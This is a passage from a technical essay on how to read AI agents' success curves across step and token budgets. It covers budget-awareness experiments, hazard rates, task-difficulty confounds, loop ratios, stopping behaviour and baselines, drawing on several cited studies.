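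If the evaluator tells the agent its budget, each budget needs its own runs, and the curve should join the points $P_{10}(10)$, $P_{20}(20)$ and so on. This curve can fall as the budget grows, because the agent may choose a different plan for a larger budget and do worse.

### Telling agents their budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found large effects from telling agents how many tool calls they had left. Their "Budget Tracker" adds a count of used and remaining calls after each tool response. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Gemini 3 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, they got these results:

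| Limit on tool calls | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker added 18.6 points while the average number of calls hardly changed (46.0 without it, 45.7 with it). In a customer-service test with a limit of 10 calls, it raised the success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%.

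The tracker can also keep an agent searching. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker made about 14 searches per question, whether the limit was 30 or 100. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, so raising the limit made little difference. With the tracker, its accuracy continued to rise at larger budgets, which shows that the plateau depended on the budget information the agent received.

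However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of knowing the budget. The tracker's instructions for web searches also included advice for each budget level, such as trying three to five varied searches while over 70% of the budget remained and making only one focused search when the budget was low. The coding agent got nearly the same instructions. Some of the improvement may come from that advice or from the longer prompt.

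*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to address the second possibility. Some agents got a sentence stating their token budget, and others got a sentence of similar length saying only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. If both sentences had the same effect, the budget information could not be the cause.

The main part of the 5,835-run experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, to repair 136 short Python programs. After each attempt, the model received the number of hidden tests its program had passed. Each condition had four runs per task, or 544 in total, and the enforced budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

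| Condition | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No budget stated or enforced | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the budget without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. (Even the runs without a stated budget had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which a quarter of them reached, so the true cost of the limit may be higher.)

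Agents that were told their budget did 2.8 points worse than agents given an irrelevant placebo sentence (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), which rules out any sizeable benefit. Both groups did better than agents given no extra sentence, by 4.4 and 7.2 points respectively, so without the placebo, stating the budget would have appeared to help modestly. With a tighter budget of about one attempt, the difference from the placebo was −4.2 points (interval −8.1 to −0.2). Nabi and colleagues had predicted that stating the budget would help or at least do no harm.

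Another test gave agents a running countdown, which is closer to the Budget Tracker. These agents solved 58.0% of tasks, compared with 58.7% for agents given an irrelevant message at every turn, though each condition had only 138 runs.

Strangely, a remark about automated evaluations helped at all. Nabi and colleagues think that adding almost any sentence changes the model's behaviour a little, but they tested only one placebo, and reminding the model that it was being evaluated might itself have had an effect. Either way, a curve depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and here an irrelevant sentence had a larger effect than the budget information.

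The experiment also roughly tests whether a long run can be used to estimate the score of a short one. The unlimited agents had the same prompt as the agents with a secret limit, so their curve should have been at about 53.5% after 1,532 tokens. Agents that knew the limit scored 57.9%, so an estimate from the long curve would have been 4.4 points too low. This error seems to come more from the presence of an extra sentence in the prompt than from the sentence's meaning.

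### Why the two experiments disagree

An 18.6-point gain is much larger than the placebo effect that Nabi and colleagues measured, so the added text alone probably doesn't explain it, although the models and tasks were different. A better explanation may be that the two harnesses handle submission differently. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent has to submit its work before the limit. An agent that knows it has three calls left can stop testing and submit, while an uninformed agent may lose a finished repair. The results without the tracker fit this explanation, since ten more calls raised the success rate from 36.8% to 53.2%, which suggests that many runs were close to finishing at call 50. In the placebo experiment, the harness tested every program as it arrived, so the agent had no submission deadline.

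The agents also had more to plan in the first experiment, where they made about 46 calls per task. A budget of two attempts leaves few choices about how to divide it.

Finally, tool calls are easier to count than tokens. Each action uses one call, but an agent can't easily predict how many tokens its next attempt will take. When Nabi and colleagues stated a budget of 1,532 tokens without enforcing it, agents used 9,281 on average, only 8% less than agents that weren't told of a budget. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a limit on turns.

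*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that agents have trouble with token budgets. The study recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, replayed each run up to a certain turn, and asked the model how much more it would need to finish or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On tasks limited by tokens or turns, even the best model's estimated range contained the true figure less than half the time.

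The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they were still predicting success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run once the model predicted that success was impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Lin and colleagues collected these predictions after the runs, so they don't show whether an agent would act on them during a run.

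This evidence suggests that evaluators can reasonably estimate short-budget results from long runs if the agent doesn't know its limit. If the agent knows its limit and must submit before reaching it, evaluators should run at least one short budget separately to see how far the long run's curve is from the actual short-budget result.

### What to publish with a curve

Most evaluations leave out information needed to interpret such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 93% gave no limit on turns and 77% gave no time limit. Nearly half (46%) didn't say how many answers a model could submit, and 56% didn't give the number of runs per task. When an evaluation gives no limit on turns, readers can't tell whether it had one.

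A published curve should state:

- the model version, its reasoning effort and the harness, including what happens when a conversation gets too long for the model
- the tasks, the number of runs on each, and any runs that the evaluator repeated or left out
- the unit on the horizontal axis and what it includes
- every limit on a run, and the share of runs that each limit ended
- the exact prompt, including anything it says about the budget or the scoring
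- how many answers the agent may submit, what it learns after each one, and which answer counts
- how many successes came in the second half of the budget.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models using the same procedure and the same wide range of budgets. If that is too expensive, the last item on the list at least shows where a larger budget might change the result. That number is zero for A and six of eight for B.

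## What the shape of a curve reveals about an agent's decisions

An evaluator might conclude from the curves of A, B and C that A works steadily until it reaches the limit of its ability, B explores before it acts, and C commits to its first idea. Other explanations fit the curves equally well, and a developer would fix different things depending on which explanation they accepted.

### The success hazard

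To get the success hazard, the chance that a still-unsolved run succeeds at the next step, we divide the curve's rise at step $t$ by the share of runs that were unsolved just before it:

$$h(t) = \frac{P(t)-P(t-1)}{1-P(t-1)}$$

With only ten runs, the hazard varies erratically from step to step, so the table below pools five steps at a time. The hazard for each block is the number of successes divided by the total number of steps that unsolved runs took in that block. A had four successes in steps 6 to 10, and its unsolved runs took 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 steps in that block, so its hazard was 4/20, or 20%.

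| Steps | Hazard, A | Hazard, B | Hazard, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 8.7% | 0% | 12.8% |
| 6–10 | 20% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 11–15 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 16–20 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| All 20 | 9.3% | 5.6% | 4.4% |

The bottom row is the expected steps per success turned upside down. A had one success per 10.75 steps, or 9.3%.

The table assumes that failed runs last all 20 steps. If C quits at step 5 whenever it fails, its zeros after that step describe runs that have already ended, and the hazard for active runs is undefined there.

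Ten runs is also a very small sample. If A's true hazard were 9.3% at every step, its last two runs would have a 12% chance of going from step 10 to step 20 without a success. If B's were 5.6% at every step, it would have a 6% chance of solving nothing in its first five steps. Either stretch could be luck, even though both look meaningful on a plot, especially since we picked them out after seeing the curves.

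### Three shapes and their rival explanations

An agent that guesses afresh at every step and learns nothing from its failures has a constant hazard $h$, so its curve is $P(t) = 1-(1-h)^t$. At a hazard of 10%, about half the runs have succeeded by step 7, and about half of the rest succeed in the next seven steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares this to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The curve flattens from the start because fewer runs are left to succeed, even though the agent is no worse at step 50 than at step 1, so flattening alone doesn't show that an agent is running out of ideas.

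An agent that learns can also produce a constant hazard. Suppose half the tasks are impossible, and on the other half the agent's hazard rises from 20% at step 1 to 22.5%, 26%, 32%, 42% and finally 65% at step 6. The impossible tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved tasks, which offsets the agent's improvement and keeps the hazard across all tasks at 10% at each of the six steps.

B's curve stays flat and then climbs. This can happen because the tasks need preliminary steps, or because the agent gathers information before committing to a plan, wastes its first few steps, or finds the answer early and checks it at length before submitting.

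C's fast start and long plateau could mean that it can't abandon its first plan, repeats itself, or gives up. The same curve could come from a benchmark with five easy tasks and five impossible ones, in which case C's behavior doesn't explain the plateau. A cap in the harness can also produce a plateau.

### Easy tasks leave first

A mixture of difficulties can mislead even when no task is impossible, as the pooled curve for WSAT showed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per step of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 5% chance per step in the other half, and these chances never change during a run.

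| Step | Hard tasks as a share of unsolved tasks | Hazard over all tasks | Solved by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 20.5% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 78% | 14.8% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 87% | 10.7% | 56.1% |
| 5 | 93% | 8.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 96% | 6.7% | 62.5% |

The hazard falls by three quarters in six steps, although nothing about the agent has changed.

A smooth range of difficulties has the same effect. If the chance of success per step is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, the share still unsolved after $t$ steps is $1/(t+1)$. The hazard over all tasks at step $t$ is also $1/(t+1)$, so it drops from 50% at step 1 to 9% at step 10.

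Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data on 128 mathematics problems. They counted independent attempts at a problem rather than steps within a run. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as a constant hazard predicts. Averaged across problems, that chance fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a small share of the problems had extremely low chances of success.

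Mixed difficulty has also complicated a debate about METR's time horizons, which describe how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it, so the hazard here is the chance of failing per minute of human work. In 2025, Ord proposed that this hazard was roughly constant for each agent, but warned in a footnote that it could appear to fall if tasks with different constant hazards were averaged. A year later, Ord concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

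Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling, a constant and a rising hazard within each task can all produce exactly the same curve if the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way, so the curve alone can't show which kind of hazard an agent has. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper that used repeated runs to correct for difficulty and found rising hazards in METR's data. Researchers have therefore read METR's results in all three ways.

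### Repeated runs

Repeated runs help because two runs at the same task face the same difficulty. The steady agent in the table above solves 62.5% of tasks by step 6. So does a fading agent, whose hazard is the same on every task but falls from 27.5% to 6.7% as it runs out of ideas. If each attempts every task twice, the steady agent succeeds both times on 52% of tasks and the fading agent on 39%. With 100 tasks, each of these two figures has a standard error of about five points, so a much smaller benchmark couldn't reliably distinguish the agents.

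Zhao applies the same idea to time horizons. In one example, three agents have identical curves. At the task length where each succeeds half the time, the formula gives a 33% chance of two successes out of two if the hazard falls within tasks, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises. Detecting the difference between 33% and 36% would take a lot of data.

The method assumes the runs are independent apart from the shared task. An agent that does almost the same thing on every run will get the same result each time, and this will look like a difference in difficulty between tasks.

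Time horizons compare tasks of different lengths, so using them to describe what happens within a run means assuming that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on a synthetic task in four experiments with two models. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered the accuracy of the first steps. A success curve doesn't need this assumption because it follows the same runs from one step to the next.

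Evaluators with many runs per task can go further and fit a statistical model to every step of every unsolved run. Bogdanov and colleagues did this in their version of the marshmallow test. Their model gives each step its own level and adds the effects of the test conditions. For success curves, we could add an effect for each task:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \text{step effect} + \text{agent effect} + \text{task effect}$$

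If the step effects still fall after this adjustment, differences between tasks probably don't fully explain the decline. But the estimates can be badly biased when each task has only a few runs.

Even on a single task, a falling hazard doesn't prove that every run is getting worse. Runs that avoid early mistakes finish first, which leaves the runs that made them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average hazard across surviving runs from the hazard of one run with a particular history. It cites older results in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because difficult edits fail more often. It also cites a result that controls for the task and the model, in which a tool call that departed from the expected sequence was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance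 that the next call would depart from it too.

### Baselines and ablations

An optimal baseline shows whether the tasks themselves could explain a slow start. Based on the shortest solutions to our ten tasks, a perfect agent would have solved 60% of them by step 5. B had solved none by then, so necessary preliminary steps can't explain its delay. B may still have been gathering information. The shortest solutions don't include steps for that, but a baseline of first-time human players would.

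C kept pace with the perfect agent up to step 4, then plateaued where the tasks start to need five or more steps. It may be unable to plan that far ahead, or it may stop trying after four steps.

A random or do-nothing baseline shows how much success an agent can achieve without making good decisions. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) introduced WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. One task is a control in which the object is already in its container at the start. All eight vision-language models tested succeeded at this task, and two of them succeeded at no other.

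An ablation removes one part of an agent and measures what changes. *TIDE* removes the agent's access to its earlier steps, leaving only the task and the latest observation. Its memory index is the area under the curve with the history minus the area without it. A positive index means the history helps.

In AlfWorld, where the agent has to remember which rooms and cupboards it has searched, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an index of +59.0 points. This equaled its entire area with the history, so it solved practically nothing without it. In FrozenLake, where the agent can see the whole grid, Phi-4-reasoning had an index of −21.9 points because its area was 48.8% with the history and 70.7% without it.

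Phi-4-reasoning solved 62 of the 100 FrozenLake tasks with its history. Without it, the model must have solved at least 71, because the area under a success curve can't exceed the final success rate. At least nine of the tasks it failed with its history were therefore within its ability, which the plateau in the original curve couldn't show.

*TIDE* concludes that harmful memory is common in FrozenLake, where seven of the 17 models have a negative index. Five of those seven are between −0.5 and −2.2, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. Removing the history also shortens the prompt, so length could matter as well as content. But a shorter prompt isn't always enough, since the areas of four small models fell in 19 of 20 comparisons when they worked from their own summaries.

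### Do efficient agents avoid loops?

*TIDE* also measures repetition. A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one before it. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to loops. If an agent's only actions are five attempts to open the same locked door, the last four are loops, so its loop ratio is 80%. The first attempt doesn't count because finding out that the door is locked is useful.

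| Model | FrozenLake: loop ratio | FrozenLake: area | WebShop: loop ratio | WebShop: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 4.6% | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 49.0% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 46.1% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24.3% | 50.8% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| GLM-4-32B | 5.1% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 17.2% |
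| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

In the paper's results, the loop ratio is above 10% in 18 of the 85 combinations of model and environment, and eight of the 17 models account for all 18. By my reading, the paper's claim that most of the models have remarkably high loop ratios is therefore too strong.

Its main claim is that looping rarely is necessary but not sufficient for efficient improvement. The results clearly support the "not sufficient" part, since Llama-3.1-8B rarely looped in FrozenLake but still solved only 12% of the tasks.

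Whether a low loop ratio is necessary for a large area under the curve depends on what counts as large. In FrozenLake, every model with an area above 60% had a loop ratio below 10%. But Phi-4, with a quarter of its actions in loops, had a slightly larger area than GLM-4-32B, with a twentieth. The claim rests on a correlation across FrozenLake tasks for four models, and some correlation is unavoidable. A run that succeeds in four steps has no time for a long loop, while an agent on a hard task has many chances to repeat itself. Loops may therefore be a result of failure as well as a cause.

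The same problem affects a comparison of recorded desktop runs. UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an area of 26.3% in runs without loops and 5.3% in runs with them, but the runs with loops may have been on harder tasks. *TIDE* also found that models choose their actions with less randomness during loops, and attributes the loops to overconfidence. But repeating an action in the conversation may also make a model more likely to produce it again, in which case the loop causes the confidence.

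A low loop ratio doesn't prove that an agent is adapting. In WorldLeague, a robot's movement sometimes stops early because an arm has reached its limit or something is in the way. GPT-6.1-Sol immediately repeated the same command after such a stop in only 13 of 1,382 cases, but it ran into the same kind of stop within the next three decisions 61% of the time. It was trying different actions without getting past the obstacle, which a measure of exact repeats would miss.

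### When agents stop

A WorldLeague run ends when the agent declares that it has finished or when it runs out of decisions. Zhou and colleagues recorded how much of the budget each model had used when it made a declaration that turned out to be unsuccessful:

| Model | Tasks achieved, out of 60 | Unsuccessful declarations | Median share of budget used before them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.14.0 | 1 | 37 | 15% |
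| Gemini-Decision-1 | 1 | 54 | 19% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 8 | 9 | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 23 | 87% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 | 8 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2 | 54 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 46 | 96% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2 | 7 | 100% |

Gemini-Decision-1 completed one task and Qwen3.8-27B completed two, so both success curves must be almost flat. Each model also made 54 unsuccessful declarations, but Gemini typically made them after using a fifth of its budget, while Qwen made them near the end of its budget.

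The curves are weak evidence that Gemini is hasty or Qwen persistent. Qwen used up much of its budget without moving the robot because 70% of its decisions contained no valid command. Gemini and Jev had a different interface, in which they chose a command from a fixed list and could repeat it up to eight times in one decision, so they may have needed fewer decisions to do the same work. Declaring completion was the only way to end a run early, so some declarations may have come from agents that were giving up. Each model attempted each task only once.

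To find out what happens when agents are free to quit, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, added a check after every action, in which the same model decided whether the run should stop. Their models are now old, but the experiment is a useful one because it changes the stopping rule directly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Environment | Success rate, no check | Success rate, with check | Average steps, no check | Average steps, with check |
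|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 23.1% | 20.9% | 33.4 | 9.6 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 41.1% | 16.1% | 27.1 | 6.6 |

In AlfWorld, the check removed over two thirds of the steps but very few of the successes, while in BabyAI it removed more than half of the successes. A developer could not have predicted this difference from knowing only that the agent often got stuck.

Lu and colleagues also count "redundancy steps", which are the steps after the last new sub-goal in a failed run. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 13.8 of them in AlfWorld, with a limit of 40 steps. This count can overstate redundancy, because it includes steps in a search that would have reached a new sub-goal at step 41.

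### Long failures in software repair

In 2025, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* compared two agents that used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands solved 53.0% and Tools + Claude solved 49.0%. Tools + Claude reached 80% of its successes within 19 rounds, while OpenHands took 25. Because failed runs were much longer than successful ones, the study recommends that agents learn to stop unproductive attempts.

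These figures come from separate curves for successes and failures, each of which ends at 100%. Multiplying the success figures by the final success rate gives points on a cumulative success curve. OpenHands had solved about 42% of all tasks by round 25, and Tools + Claude about 39% by round 19.

We can't tell from the separate curves whether round 25 is a good time to stop OpenHands. About 53 of its successes came after that round. About 47 of its 235 failed runs lasted more than 54 rounds, but we don't know how many of the others were still active at round 25. If only those 47 were, more than half of the runs still active at that point went on to succeed. If all 235 were, only 18% did. In either case, stopping every run at round 25 would have lowered OpenHands' success rate by nearly 11 percentage points.

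Task difficulty could again explain the long failures. Success rates were only 13% to 20% on tasks that would take a person at least an hour to fix. But the researchers also read the records of 150 tasks on which at least one tool had failed, and found agents that kept rewriting the same piece of code with trivial changes. Others misread their test results or lost track of their goal. Unlike the number of rounds, such records can show that an agent was stuck.

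### Exploring or committing early

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%, but took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it solved. The other agents took about as many steps as the reference. Xue and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploring a website widely, as Operator did, and committing to a plan early, as the other agents did, which tended to get stuck in dead ends.

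All of these agents have since been superseded. The results only partly fit the trade-off. Claude Computer Use 3.7 committed early but still solved 56.3% of the tasks, not far behind Operator. The other four agents that committed early solved about 30%, so early commitment can't be the main reason for their low scores.

Like other averages over successful runs, these ratios cover different tasks for each agent. Not all of Operator's extra steps were exploration. Xue and colleagues found from its records that it routinely went back over the requirements and corrected missing or wrong search filters. Exploring, checking and correcting mistakes all add steps, so an evaluator has to look at an agent's actions to tell which it is doing.

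### What a curve can rule out

A rising hazard is more informative than a falling one. If the hazard on every task is constant or falling, the hazard over all tasks can't rise, because the agent tends to finish the easier tasks first and the harder ones remain. So a rise too large to be chance means that something changes during the runs. The agent may be learning, completing necessary preparations or hurrying as a deadline approaches. B's hazard rises, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

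If an agent solves a task so early that it hasn't yet seen the information it needs, it can't have worked out the answer during the run. It may have known the answer from training, found a shortcut or benefited from a faulty checker.

A plateau rules out much less. C's five failed runs produce the same flat line whether C quits at step 5, repeats one action until step 20 or tries 15 sensible ideas that don't work. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't settle which of these happened either. Bogdanov and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's choices had almost no effect on how often they gave in, but changed the reasons they stated. The reasons also depended on the role the agent was playing. Agents playing children cited impulse for 54% of their decisions to give in, while those playing older people cited weighing costs and benefits for 64% of theirs. The researchers treat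 these explanations as text produced by the models, not as evidence of what caused the decisions.

Changing one thing at a time is a better test of why C stops succeeding. If it quits too soon, telling it to continue should produce some late successes. If it is looping, blocking repeated actions should help. If neither change helps but other agents can solve the same tasks, C probably lacks an ability the tasks require.

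Such tests need a plain retry as a control. In the 2025 study of software repair, adding a supervising agent solved 24 of 108 tasks (22%) that OpenHands had failed, which suggests that poor decisions, rather than impossible tasks, caused at least some of the failures. But in the FC-SWE experiment, fresh second attempts with no supervisor solved between 14% and 19% of the failed tasks. The models were different, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but some of the 24 repairs may have needed only another try.
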